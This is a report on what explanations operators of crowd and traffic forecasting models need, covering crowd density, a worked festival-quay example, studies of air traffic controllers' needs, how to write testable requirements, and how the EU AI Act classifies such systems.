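# Explanation requirements for predictive models used in transport and crowd-management decisions

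## The decisions, the people who take them and the forecasts they use

Predictive models in transport and crowd management estimate how busy a road, railway line or public space will be minutes or hours ahead. City governments, railways and event organisers are bringing them into control rooms, alongside existing camera feeds and radio channels. An operator is the person who acts on the model's output, such as a traffic controller, a station supervisor or a festival's crowd manager. Operators seldom built the model, and they may have only minutes to decide whether to believe it. An explanation here means information that helps an operator understand why the model gave an output, how far to rely on it and what follows from it. What needs explaining depends first on the decision the operator has to make.

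### Three kinds of decision

Operators use forecasts mainly to reroute people or vehicles, order closures, or send alerts. The division of powers over these decisions differs from country to country.

| | Rerouting | Closure | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually decides | Traffic controller, train dispatcher, air traffic supervisor | Police or a joint event team, with the station operator | City or district command room |
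| Time to decide | Minutes to a few hours | Minutes, unless planners scheduled it | Minutes |
| Undoing it | Possible, but the delays have already spread | Possible but slow, because a queue has formed outside | Impossible once sent |
| Cost of acting needlessly | Congestion somewhere else | Stranded people, crowding at the barrier | Alarm, and less attention to the next message |
| Cost of failing to act | Jams, late trains, slow emergency vehicles | Injury and death by crushing | People keep walking towards the danger |

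Rerouting a train is hard to undo. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes control-centre staff who change a train's speed, path or platform. They have minutes to decide after an accident or a technical failure, and may have a few hours when there is a temporary obstruction. On a densely used network, one local change delays other trains, and the delays spread into later hours, so reversing the change does not restore the timetable. Air traffic supervisors face a similar choice when they split or merge sectors, the regions into which they divide the airspace. Road operators use signals and diversions, and acting late is itself a hazard. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics*, by Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues (2026), lists outdated route recommendations and late emergency responses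 among the results of delayed data.

Seoul has some of the most explicit rules for closures. In October 2022 a crowd crush in a narrow alley in Itaewon, a nightlife district, killed 159 people. The Asia Business Daily's *Yongsan District Implements Four-Stage Crowd Management for a Safe Halloween in Itaewon* (2025) describes the local district's scheme for Halloween 2025, adopted under a revised law that makes the head of the local government responsible even when an event has no official organiser. At the "caution" stage staff encourage people to keep to the right. At "congestion" they separate the station's entrances and exits by direction. At "severe congestion" they consider text alerts, a call to disperse and running trains through Itaewon Station without stopping. A joint situation room carries out the measures. The Korea Times' *Police to deploy 7,800 personnel nationwide for crowd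 safety during Halloween* (2026) reports that the police had a comparable power in 2026 and were to restrict entry wherever density became dangerous.

Some closures are planned in advance and need no forecast on the night. Financial News reports that Seoul Metro scheduled its trains to pass Jonggak Station, next to the New Year's Eve bell-ringing, without stopping from 11 p.m. to 1 a.m. Unscheduled closures are harder to decide. Closing a gate unnecessarily loses some trade and causes considerable anger, but people can die if it stays open too long, which is a reason to close early and on weaker evidence. However, the people turned away may crowd the next alley or station, so closing whenever the forecast is high can also be dangerous.

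Alerts can go to control rooms or to the public, and a false alarm has very different consequences in each case. *핼러윈 당일 '이태원로 전면 통제'…서울시, 인파 밀집 14곳 집중관리* (김, 2026) describes Seoul's plan for Halloween 2026, in which cameras that detect five to six people per square metre automatically set off an alarm in the control rooms of the city, the districts, the police and the fire service. A false alarm there wastes a few minutes of staff time. The emergency text message to the public is a separate step, taken when danger signs appear, and it can't be recalled once it reaches people's phones.

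Each of these actions must be decided on by a certain time to be useful. Mussi and colleagues call this the Last Time To Decide and calculate it by subtracting the time an action needs from the deadline. Their example is an overloaded power line, but the same calculation applies to opening or closing a gate. The operator has from the forecast's arrival until that time to decide, and crowd measures shorten this period considerably. In *Predicting and preventing crowds*, an interview published by the Mobility Innovation Centre Delft (MICD), the traffic researcher Serge Hoogendoorn says that extra enforcement staff usually need at least 15 minutes to arrive. If the controller calls them only when the cameras show a problem, they arrive after it has developed.

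### From sensors to a forecast

A crowd forecast starts with counting. Cameras with image-recognition software estimate how many people are in view, and counters on walkways record how many pass in each direction. Ticket gates and fare cards show who has entered a station. Phones provide rougher estimates, based on the masts they connect to or the location data that apps collect. Software turns all this data into regular series, such as one count every 90 seconds, and a model predicts the next values. The forecast horizon is how far ahead the model predicts. The model runs again as new counts come in.

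SAIL is a five-day maritime festival that draws about 2.5 million people to central Amsterdam. In *Towards Reliable Zero-Shot Crowd Forecasting*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) used data from 11 sensors at the 2025 festival, each counting in two directions, to forecast one hour ahead in 90-second steps. A laptop produced each forecast in less than half a second. The researchers regard 30 minutes' warning as a favourable window for many crowd measures, so almost all of that time is left for people to decide and act. They filled missing counts with zeros, a common and convenient practice that in a live control room would make a broken sensor look like an empty street.

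Most models learn from past data, but the SAIL festival had almost none because it takes place every five years and the pandemic stopped the 2020 edition. In *Short-term crowd forecasting for SAIL2025*, Daamen, Hari and colleagues (2026) therefore built a model that learned only from live sensor, weather and event data while the festival ran. It combines a large set of decision trees, retrained periodically, with a Kalman filter, a method that corrects a running estimate each time a new measurement arrives. The model produces a four-hour forecast with a range meant to contain the true value nine times in ten. Li and colleagues addressed the same shortage of data by testing general-purpose forecasting models that Google and Amazon had already trained on large collections of unrelated time series.

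Neither approach helps if the cause of a surge is missing from the inputs. *How Good Are Time-Series Foundation Models for Pedestrian Crowd Count Forecasting?* (2026) compares seven models on the same festival. On the evening of 23 August 2025, the count at one busy sensor fell after its peak, then rose again between 20:00 and 21:20 because of the fireworks. None of the models predicted the second rise. Their only input was the sensor's past counts, and the three earlier days in the training data contained no similar rise. Control-room staff with a copy of the programme would have known about the fireworks, but they would have known to adjust the forecast only if they also knew that the models had not used the programme.

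Other systems use a wider range of data. The model in MICD's *Crowd Safety Manager*, built for crowds at the beach and boulevard, uses visitor numbers, traffic on the access roads, and how full the hotels and car parks are. Fiorista's *Sensing and Predicting Urban Rail Platform Crowding Using Emerging Data Sources* uses fare-card transactions to help forecast crowding on individual rail platforms.

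Authorities now use these tools routinely, although what they call prediction is often measurement. For Halloween 2026, Seoul used 361 of its 1,094 crowd-sensing cameras, covering 14 districts, along with drones and density estimates from phone masts, according to 김. Nearly 160,000 people gathered in Itaewon and Hongdae that weekend, and *Costumes, drug scare and tributes to victims mark Halloween weekend in Seoul* (Lim, 2026) reports no major safety incidents. The cameras may have helped, but so may the 3,271 safety staff in the plan, and their effects can't be separated using one weekend. Seoul's alarm responds to the current density measured by cameras, which leaves less time to respond than a forecast of the same density would.

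Rotterdam has a dashboard that combines traffic, parking, weather and phone-app data, and city staff used it during the 2025 marathon. *Crowd monitoring*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes the dashboard as an additional tool that does not determine the decision. The police, municipal enforcement officers and emergency services coordinate in the same control room. HSD Foundation's *Digital Twin Keeps SAIL Amsterdam on Course* (2025) lists around 20 partner organisations under the regional safety authority at the SAIL event. "The operator" is therefore often several people from different services, with different training, who look at the same screen.

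### Crowd density and when it becomes dangerous

Crowd density is the number of people per square metre. Planning limits are well below the densities that kill people. *Static crowd density (general)*, a reference page by the crowd-safety specialist G. Keith Still, cites British guidance of 2 people per square metre for events, 4 for a moving queue and 4.7 for standing areas at sports grounds, and gives 5 as the upper limit for any standing crowd. He also criticises the 4.7 figure for leaving out body size, because a limit that suits teenagers may be too high for large adults in winter coats.

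As a crowd gets denser, people first slow down. According to guidelines from WA Health (2022), the Western Australian health department, normal walking speed is 1.5 metres per second, but it falls below 0.5 at a density of 4 people per square metre. Above 6 people per square metre, people often lose control and fall, or the crowd lifts them off the ground. *A high-density crowd state judgment model based on entropy theory* associates sustained densities of 6 to 8 people per square metre with compressed lungs and difficulty breathing. *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters* quotes the engineer John Fruin, who describes a crowd at about 7 people per square metre as "almost a fluid mass".

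When bodies touch in a dense crowd, pushes add up across hundreds of people, and the resulting force can injure them. *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (Chatagnon, Tordeux and Chraibi, 2025) describes two ways this happens. In the first, pressure on the upper body or bad air low down in the crowd leads to fainting and asphyxia. In the second, someone loses balance and pins a neighbour, and the fall spreads. According to the same review, standard pedestrian models, which assume that people steer around each other, lose accuracy at these densities, so a forecast can be least accurate where the operator most needs it.

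The best measurement of the density at which people in a crowd lose control of their movement comes from Pamplona. Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*, filmed the opening of the San Fermín festival in four different years, with more than 5,000 people in a square about 50 metres by 20. When density passed 4.0 ± 0.5 people per square metre, the crowd's motion changed abruptly. Groups of hundreds began to sway together in slow orbits of about 18 seconds each, without anyone having started the motion or being able to stop it. The researchers found the same oscillations in video from the start of the 2010 Love Parade disaster in Duisburg, where density had reached about 8 people per square metre.

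None of these numbers marks a sharp boundary between safe and dangerous crowds. The Pamplona crowd averages close to 6 people per square metre when the festival opens, and it disperses safely. Chatagnon and colleagues stress that most dense crowds do, and researchers still do not know what triggers many of the accidents. Averages also hide denser spots, and Gu and colleagues found some with 9 people per square metre when the mean was near 6. *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters* argues that density alone cannot pinpoint the critical place and time, and that density multiplied by the variance of people's speeds is the better signal. It analyses the accident of 12 January 2006 during the pilgrimage near Mecca, in which flow dropped below a critical level more than 30 minutes before the crush and turbulent motion set in about 10 minutes before.

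Authorities choose different thresholds. A 2022 manual from Mapo, the Seoul district that contains Hongdae, sets the threshold for calling in the police and fire services at 4 to 5 people per square metre (Smart City Korea, 2022), whereas the city's 2026 automatic alarm goes off at 5 to 6. An operator who sees "5.0" on a screen needs to know whether it is an average or a local peak, and which authority's threshold it is being compared with.

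### Explanation, transparency and interpretability

People use "transparency", "interpretability" and "explanation" loosely, and the confusion has practical consequences for anyone buying or specifying a system. Transparency means making a system's inner workings visible, whether or not the operator can understand them. A supplier who hands over the code and all the decision trees of a crowd model has made it fully transparent without giving the station supervisor anything usable. Interpretability is a property of the model, and means how far a person can follow its computation unaided. A person can follow "people present, plus arrivals, minus departures", but not several hundred decision trees. An explanation is for a particular person with a particular decision to take. Even an interpretable model may need one, since an operator can follow the sum without knowing whether the arrivals figure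 came from a working counter.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability, in a concept paper on machine learning, as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with the appropriate level of detail and appropriate timing. An explanation is that information. The timing requirement makes the definition useful outside aviation, because it excludes a correct explanation that arrives after a gate should have been closed.

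EASA then divides explainability by audience. Operational explainability serves end users such as pilots and air traffic controllers, who need to anticipate what the system will do and understand its decisions while they work. Development and post-operations explainability serves engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want a very detailed view of how the model works internally to find errors and bias, certify the system or reconstruct an incident. Details that are useful to a developer may be meaningless to a controller. The control-room forecasts described here match EASA's Level 1, assistance to humans, in which the end user takes every decision and carries out every action.

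### A worked example: the festival quay

In this invented example, a festival uses a quay of 1,000 square metres with a single entrance gate. At 20:00 the quay holds 3,000 people, or 3.0 per square metre. Each minute 200 people arrive through the gate and 60 leave, a net gain of 140. A model forecasts 4.4 people per square metre at 20:10, and the event's safety plan sets a limit of 5.0. Closing the gate takes 4 minutes, and people who have already passed through it keep reaching the quay for 2 minutes after it closes.

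If the flows hold steady, the density *t* minutes after 20:00 is

(3,000 + 140*t*) / 1,000.

At *t* = 10 this gives the model's figure of 4.4. The quay reaches 5.0 when another 2,000 people have accumulated, which takes 2,000 / 140, or about 14.3 minutes, so it happens shortly after 20:14. Closure needs 6 minutes to take full effect, so if arrivals continue at 200 a minute throughout, a crowd manager who receives the forecast at 20:00 has about 8.3 minutes to order it.

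The screen shows a figure of 4.4 for 20:10, which is below the quay's limit of 5.0. But by 20:10, it has been too late for almost two minutes to keep the quay under that limit by closing the gate.

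## Finding out what operators need explained

The crowd manager on the quay needs to know the latest time to order the gate closed, about 20:08, and couldn't get that from knowing how the model works. A project team can easily miss a need like this if it picks an explanation method first and then looks for somewhere on the screen to put the output. It is safer to choose the method last, after writing down the decision, the minutes available to make it and the questions the operator will ask.

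### The questions operators ask

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, treat an explanation as the answer to a question. They compiled a bank of questions that users might ask about an AI system, matched them to the methods that can answer them, and discussed the result with 20 design practitioners at IBM. One of these designers worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users wanted the reason for each prediction because their next step depended on it: they could do nothing about bad weather, but a quick phone call might fix a smaller problem. The right response to a crowd forecast also depends on the reason behind it. If the quay is filling because something is blocking the exit, staff can clear it, but if a ferry has just docked, they can only manage the people coming off it.

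The designers ranked questions about why the system gave a particular output near the top, and ranked what-if questions and questions about accuracy low. This ranking should not be applied to control rooms, because the designers were speaking for their users, few products offered what-if answers at the time, and accuracy ranked lowest where the decisions were less critical. An operator with eight minutes to close a gate could clearly use what-if answers and information about accuracy.

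Five questions matter most for the decisions in this report.

| Question | Content that answers it | On the quay at 20:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Why this? | The one or two inputs that drive the forecast | 200 people arrive each minute and 60 leave |
| Why not that? | What separates the forecast, or the action, from the alternative the operator had in mind | Extra stewards need 15 minutes, and the quay reaches its limit in 14.3 |
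| What changed? | The inputs that differ from the previous forecast | Arrivals rose from 150 to 200 a minute, which raised the figure for 20:10 from 3.9 to 4.4 |
| How sure? | A range, the past record of such ranges, and the state of the sensors | The range for 20:10, and whether the gate counters are working |
| What if I wait? | The result of each delay, and the last useful moment | Each minute of delay adds 0.14 people per square metre to the peak |

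### Why people ask for contrasts

Someone who asks "Why is the forecast 4.4?" usually expected another value, such as 3.9, and wants to know what accounts for the difference rather than see a list of causes. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller's survey of more than 250 social science publications, calls the event that happened the fact and the one that didn't the foil. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the fact occurred rather than the foil. People mostly ask for explanations when something surprises them, and the foil is what they had expected. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), which builds on the IBM question bank, also links "why not?" to unexpected predictions.

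People often leave the foil unstated, although the right answer depends on it. In one of Miller's examples, Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot. That explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason for doing either. On the quay, a crowd manager who is told that "200 people a minute are arriving" learns why the density is rising, but not why closing the gate would be better than calling more staff.

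A contrast also shortens the answer. An explanation of why a program labelled a picture as a beetle and not a spider only needs to mention that the animal has six legs, while a full account would also cover its eyes, wings and lack of a stinger. Contrasts can be between outcomes, places or times. An operator may ask why the quay is filling rather than emptying, why the quay is filling and the promenade isn't, or why the forecast is higher than it was five minutes ago (the "what changed?" question).

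Some philosophers deny that every "why" question is contrastive. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, argue that people who ask out of curiosity may want the whole chain of causes. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) reports Temple's objection that "why P rather than Q?" only means "why is it true that P and not Q?" The dispute makes little difference to a control room, because Van Bouwel and Weber agree that unexpected events, which are the ones operators need help with, typically prompt contrastive questions. A trainee or an investigator may well want the whole chain.

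Experiments give contrastive explanations moderate support. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) analysed responses from 104 members of the public who had read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Participants received a full explanation of each action, a contrastive one or none. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones for both systems, with medians of 3.5 against 3.0 and 3.67 against 3.17 on a five-point scale. People preferred the contrastive version in two of the six scenarios and the full version in two others. Giving an explanation had no clear advantage over giving none, and in two scenarios people who got no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than those who got the full one. Both systems were trustworthy, so the experiment can't show whether contrastive explanations help people notice mistakes.

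In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had 628 participants work on an exercise-recommendation task with help from an AI system. Participants who saw explanations comparing the system's choice with the one a person would probably have made improved their own skill at the task more than those who saw one-sided explanations, and their decisions were no less accurate. This is encouraging for crowd managers, who will sometimes have to work without the model, but the study measured only short-term learning and involved no operators.

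The choice of foil affects how useful the answer is. One of Winikoff's contrastive explanations gave only the reason the robot had not flipped a pancake by throwing it, and left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants preferred the full explanation, probably because throwing the pancake had never occurred to them. Natural foils in a control room include the previous forecast, the limit in the safety plan and the other actions the plan allows. Where none of these fits, the operator should be able to choose another.

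### Eight air traffic controllers and eleven goals

Researchers have usually shown air traffic controllers (ATCOs) a finished display and asked for their opinion, and in some earlier trials controllers preferred the version without explanations. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues began by asking whether controllers need explanations at all, in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025). They recruited eight licensed controllers from four countries, with an average of 7.8 years' experience. Three were also instructors.

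Each session was held by video call and lasted two to three and a half hours. It began with an interview about AI and about the explanations the controllers had received in training. The researchers then described a busy sector at peak traffic, where an AI system detects a conflict between two aircraft and advises turning one and changing the altitude of the other. They went through eleven goals that a controller might have in this situation, adapted from a framework developed outside aviation. For each goal, they asked whether the controller would accept the advice, whether the controller would need an explanation, and what it should contain. Finally, the controllers sorted the goals, mostly by importance.

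| Goal | Who needed an explanation | Median rank (1 = most important) |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the advice is safe | Strong need | 1.50 |
| Decide whether to trust a new system | 1 yes, 2 on demand, 5 no | 3.25 |
| Balance several objectives | 4 yes, 4 no or undecided | 3.50 |
| Detect bias, such as favouring higher aircraft | Strong need | In between |
| Resolve a disagreement with the system | 4 yes, 4 no or undecided | In between |
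| Improve on the system's advice | 4 yes, 4 no or undecided | In between |
| Tell similar conflicts apart | 6 yes, 2 mainly afterwards | In between |
| Learn from the system | 6 yes, 2 mainly afterwards | In between |
| Act on advice they agree with | 1 on demand, 7 no | In between |
| Write a report | 8 yes | 9.25 |
| Brief a supervisor | 7 yes, 1 no | 9.50 |

The interviews help explain these answers. All eight controllers considered explanations very important in training, where instructors pause the simulator, point at the radar screen and talk. During live work they wanted much less. One suggested a "Why?" button that would show a short text or highlight the relevant aircraft, and another thought keywords would be enough. A controller who had already rejected the advice saw little use for an explanation, but another said an explanation could completely change the decision. For reviews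 after the event, the controllers wanted more detail, with pictures and the surrounding traffic.

The controllers requested explanations most often for writing reports and briefing supervisors, yet they ranked these two tasks as the least important. They regarded them as managers' work that does not affect the quality of live control. The two results are compatible because the researchers asked separately whether an explanation would help with a task and how much the task matters. A team that counted only the requests would build a good tool for writing reports and might neglect the safety check, which the controllers ranked first. Deciding whether to trust a new system ranked second, but five of the eight controllers saw no need for an explanation for this task, and one said that anyone who distrusts the system will distrust its explanations too.

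The seven who needed no explanation when they agreed with the system could still be wrong, because a frozen counter can lead both the model and the crowd manager to the same wrong conclusion. A sensible requirement would have the system leave out its reasons when the manager agrees with it, but still warn about faulty data without being asked.

A sample of eight is enough to discover needs but too small to measure how common they are. The controllers weren't a random sample, but even if they had been, a unanimous answer would be compatible with a true share as low as 63% at the 95% confidence level, and four out of eight with anything from 16% to 84%. The ranking of the goals is also uncertain. Fennedy and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them (p = 0.098), which means that differences at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if controllers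 had no shared order of importance. The safety check may well come first for most controllers, but the study can't establish that. The controllers' reasons are more useful to a designer than the counts, and another control room can check them with its own staff.

### Asking operators and watching them

Asking people directly whether they want an explanation invites them to say yes, because they have nothing to lose by it. Klünder (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, calls this the "why-not mentality". This mentality cannot account for all of the controllers' answers, since seven said no in the case of agreement, but it may have inflated some of the other figures.

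Klünder compared ways of asking people what they need explained at a German IT company that uses a personnel management system. Interviews produced far more distinct needs per person than focus groups or an online survey. Interviewers collected 14.8 needs per person when they asked openly first and then showed a list of possible needs, against 11.7 when they started with the list. Each of these two groups had only nine people, and the results may not carry over from office software to a control room, but asking openly first takes very little effort.

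People also overlook needs that they notice only while working. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, recorded 12 art historians thinking aloud as they used an image-search tool, without prompting them to ask for explanations. The researchers found 11 questions missing from the IBM bank, including how updates have affected the system and who is responsible for it. Both could come up at a festival where the supplier retrains the model overnight. Procter (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, draws requirements from an ethnographic study of how air traffic controllers use their present tools and what trust in those tools involves.

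For a festival, a team could watch one evening's shift and note each time someone doubts a figure or phones a colleague to check it. The team could then interview the same people, starting with open questions and then using the five questions as a checklist.

### Requirements from the power grid and a traffic intersection

Operators in other control rooms have different needs because they use forecasts differently. For *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes*, Triebe, Passow and colleagues (2025) worked with a company that runs the electricity grid across 15 US states. Its operators use forecasts of the next day's demand and correct them by hand when they have information the model lacks, sometimes under time pressure. The researchers list three needs: a simple model that people can grasp intuitively, a clear account of how each input affects the forecast in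 the current situation, and probabilities that show how uncertain the forecast is.

The second and third needs correspond to "why this?" and "how sure?". The first restricts the choice of model. That makes sense for people who edit forecasts, since an operator who thinks the model has misjudged a holiday needs to find the holiday's effect and change it. The restriction did not reduce accuracy here. The researchers' model, which adds separate parts for trend, season, recent demand, temperature and holidays, had an average error of 4.2% for whole utilities, against 5.5% for a popular method built from many decision trees. A crowd manager rarely edits a forecast and is more likely to ask what happens after a delay, a question that is not on the grid operators' list.

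*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) proposes a more general set of requirements, with nine placed under the overall requirement that a system be explainable. The system must be able to produce explanations, and its users must be able to understand them, which depends on both presentation and content. Explanations must be correct and measurably improve understanding. Their timing and scope should be adjustable, and the system needs models of the user and the surroundings.

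The researchers tried this set of requirements on an imagined traffic management system at an urban intersection. In one scenario, the system tells a passenger in an automated car about a faster route around roadworks. In the other, the driver of an emergency vehicle asks how to get through the intersection, and the system provides a route and live images to check it against. The researchers conclude that the scenarios confirm all their requirements, but this is weak support because they invented both scenarios.

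The set is still useful as a checklist for a finished draft if you add a deadline and the check on the sensors. It requires that explanations can be given before, during or after an event, but sets no deadline. It also requires explanations to follow from provably correct models, but a crowd-forecasting model can't be proven correct. An explanation may describe exactly what the model computed even when the model is wrong about the crowd, so operators need the sensor check as well.

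### Calculating the time budget

The time budget is the number of minutes from a forecast's arrival to the Last Time To Decide, after which acting no longer prevents the harm. For a space that is filling at a steady rate,

time budget = (*L* − *N*) / (*a* − *d*) − *T*

where *L* is the number of people at the limit, *N* the number there now, *a* the arrivals per minute, *d* the departures per minute and *T* the minutes the action needs to take full effect. The formula applies only while arrivals exceed departures. For closing the quay's gate at 20:00 it gives the same 14.3 − 6 = 8.3 minutes as before.

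The time left to decide depends on the action. Extra stewards need 15 minutes to arrive, so calling them at 20:00 is already too late, because they would reach the quay at 20:15, just after the density passes 5.0. The screen should show that this option is no longer available, or the crowd manager may spend some of the remaining eight minutes on it.

The time budget for a decision depends on a forecast, so it is uncertain too. If 250 people a minute arrive instead of 200, the quay reaches its limit in 10.5 minutes and the budget falls by almost half, from 8.3 minutes to 4.5. Old data also shortens the budget. If the latest count is 90 seconds old when the forecast appears, 6.8 of the 8.3 minutes remain.

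Everything the operator has to do before giving the order must also fit into this time. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a pilot on the German railways of software that recommends changes to the order or route of trains. Each recommendation shows the trains, the place and the time left to carry it out. The dispatcher reads it in a separate window, looks up the trains in the main control system and then phones the signal setter, who carries out the change. According to the paper, staff leave recommendations unused as a result, especially when there are many conflicts at once. Suppose that on the quay it takes one minute to check the count on camera and three to agree the closure with the police. That leaves 4.3 of the original 8.3 minutes for reading the forecast and deciding, or 2.8 if the count was 90 seconds old.

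The calculation also shows how far ahead the model has to forecast. With a 10-minute forecast horizon, the screen would first show 5.0 on the quay at about 20:04, when only four minutes of the budget remain. With a 20-minute horizon, the crowd manager would see the problem at 20:00 and have all 8.3 minutes.

### Writing the requirement

A usable requirement states the decision, the time available, the operator's question, the content that answers it, the format, and a test that the explanation can fail. The table lists these for the quay at 20:00. The times in the last column are examples that a team would adjust after rehearsals.

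| Decision | Time budget | Question | Content | Format | Pass test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the gate | 8.3 minutes | What if I wait? | Latest time to give the order; peak density if given now (3.8) | Clock time beside the forecast, always visible | Crowd manager states the latest time correctly within 10 seconds |
| Close the gate | 8.3 minutes | What changed? | The input that moved the forecast from 3.9 to 4.4 | One line, on request | Crowd manager names the input within 20 seconds |
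| Close the gate | 8.3 minutes | How sure? | Range for the density; any counter that has stopped | Range on the graph; warning appears unasked | Crowd manager notices a stopped counter before deciding |
| Call extra stewards | None left | Why not that? | Their arrival time (20:15) and the time the quay reaches its limit (20:14) | Option greyed out, with both times | Crowd manager doesn't place the call, and can say why |
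| Write the report | Days | Why did we act? | The forecast and inputs as they stood at the time | Saved record | A colleague who was absent can reconstruct the decision |

Tender documents often contain something closer to this:

"The system shall provide transparent and understandable explanations of its predictions in real time."

It names no user and no decision, "real time" could mean a second or a minute, and nobody can test "understandable" without knowing who has to understand what. A supplier could meet it with a chart of the model's 20 most influential inputs, which would not tell the crowd manager when to close the gate. A better version reads:

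"Whenever the forecast shows the quay reaching 5.0 people per square metre within 20 minutes, the crowd manager's screen shall show the latest time at which an order to close the gate would keep the density below 5.0. This time shall appear within five seconds of each new forecast. In at least 18 of 20 rehearsed forecasts, the crowd manager shall state it correctly within ten seconds."

Under the new version, a supplier may use any method, whether the simple formula above or a large neural network, as long as the time on the screen is right and the crowd manager can read it quickly enough.

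## What the law and regulators require

An organiser can use the tender for the quay's forecasting system to require any explanation the crowd manager needs. In some cases the law also requires one. The main law in the European Union is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which bans a few uses of AI, regulates others closely as "high-risk" and places few duties on the rest. Nearly all its rules on explanations apply only to high-risk systems, so an organiser first has to find out whether the system is high-risk.

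The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. On the quay, the software supplier is the provider and the festival organiser is the deployer. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the rules cover anyone who places a system on the EU market, including suppliers based outside the EU.

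### Duties attached to high-risk systems

Five articles of the Act matter most to people who act on forecasts.

| Article | Who must comply | What it requires | On the quay, if the system were high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Automatic recording of events throughout the system's life | Each forecast and each counter failure leaves a record |
| 13 | Provider | Output that deployers can interpret, and instructions covering accuracy, known risks and oversight | The instructions state how far off the ten-minute forecast usually is |
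| 14 | Provider, partly through measures the deployer carries out | People can understand the system's limits, notice faults, and disregard or stop it | The crowd manager knows that the model ignores the fireworks, and can overrule it |
| 26 | Deployer | Trained staff with authority to oversee the system, monitoring, and logs kept for at least six months | The organiser trains the crowd manager and keeps the logs |
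| 86 | Deployer | An explanation, on request, to a person whom a decision seriously affects | Depends on which high-risk entry applies |

Article 13 comes closest to a general requirement for explanations. Providers must make a system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", and the article sets no time limit. A crowd manager with eight minutes to act won't open a manual, but a supplier could still argue that a screen showing 4.4 meets Article 13 if it comes with a good one.

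Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It mentions this risk particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as a control-room forecast does. This awareness is of limited use, because a crowd manager can know that people trust screens too readily and still be unable to tell that a particular forecast is wrong. The provisions on understanding a system's limits and detecting anomalies are more useful, since they give a buyer grounds to demand a warning when a counter stops working.

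Article 26 requires the people who oversee a system to have training and authority. The crowd manager on the quay has to agree a closure with the police, so the organiser would need to decide beforehand who may overrule the forecast.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives the person affected by a decision a right to an explanation, but not the operator. The right covers decisions that have legal effects or affect someone similarly seriously. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article excludes critical infrastructure, so a driver sent on a long diversion by a high-risk traffic system can't use it.

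*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, amended much of the Act in July 2026 but left these five articles unchanged.

### Traffic lights and traffic dashboards

Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk. One entry covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's public summary, *AI Act*, gives "transport" as an example of critical infrastructure, but road traffic is the only form of transport the entry names. The entry does not mention railways, stations or public squares.

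The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system that monitors road traffic and adjusts the traffic lights as high-risk under this entry, because it directly affects road safety. They do not classify a platform that analyses live data to improve traffic flow as high-risk, because it provides insights without directly triggering any change, and traffic can run without it. So a system that forecasts a jam at a junction is high-risk if the software changes the lights, but not if a traffic controller reads the same forecast and changes them by hand.

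Some of the draft's other examples are hard to reconcile with this distinction. The draft treats a translation tool for conversations between a control centre and drivers as high-risk, although the tool controls nothing. It also treats as high-risk a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges and quaysides, which the Commission describes as an additional safeguard comparable to an emergency button. Predictive maintenance is not high-risk because it is only one precaution among several, yet the draft lists detecting worn parts as a safety function. A supplier whose product differs from all the examples will struggle to predict whether it is high-risk.

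The draft adds that, under the European Commission's reading, a road traffic system is high-risk only if its user is a road authority or an operator of intelligent transport systems that a member state has identified as a critical entity. Member states identify critical entities under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a separate law about keeping essential services running. A public body does not qualify if traffic management is a non-essential part of its work.

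This condition is clear in the draft but much less clear in the Act. The Act uses the directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers the assets, facilities, equipment, networks or systems needed to provide an essential service. That definition does not mention designation, so the Commission has added the condition by interpretation, and a court could reject it. The condition also means that the same software can be high-risk in one city but not in another.

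The supplier may never learn which cities are designated, because authorities can keep designations confidential. The Commission responds that suppliers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements for every customer, and that a designated authority can demand compliance in its tender without saying why.

### Emergency dispatch and the mood of a crowd

Another entry in Annex III covers AI systems that evaluate or classify emergency calls, or that dispatch the emergency services or set their priorities. It applies whether or not the user is a critical entity. According to the European Commission, a tool that analyses a call and helps the call-taker judge how severe the emergency is would be high-risk, even though a person makes the decision. A tool that only transcribes a poor-quality call would not be high-risk.

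Forecasts come under this entry only if their provider specifically intends them to decide when or where to send emergency services. The draft's wildfire examples show where the line falls:

- A system that models how a fire may spread, with no link to dispatching anyone, is outside the entry.
- A system that interprets fire-risk data in advance, so that commanders can decide where to station firefighters, is inside the entry but exempt, because it only prepares for a human assessment.
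- A system that predicts the fire's direction and clearly recommends how to allocate staff is high-risk, although it supports the staff and does not replace them.

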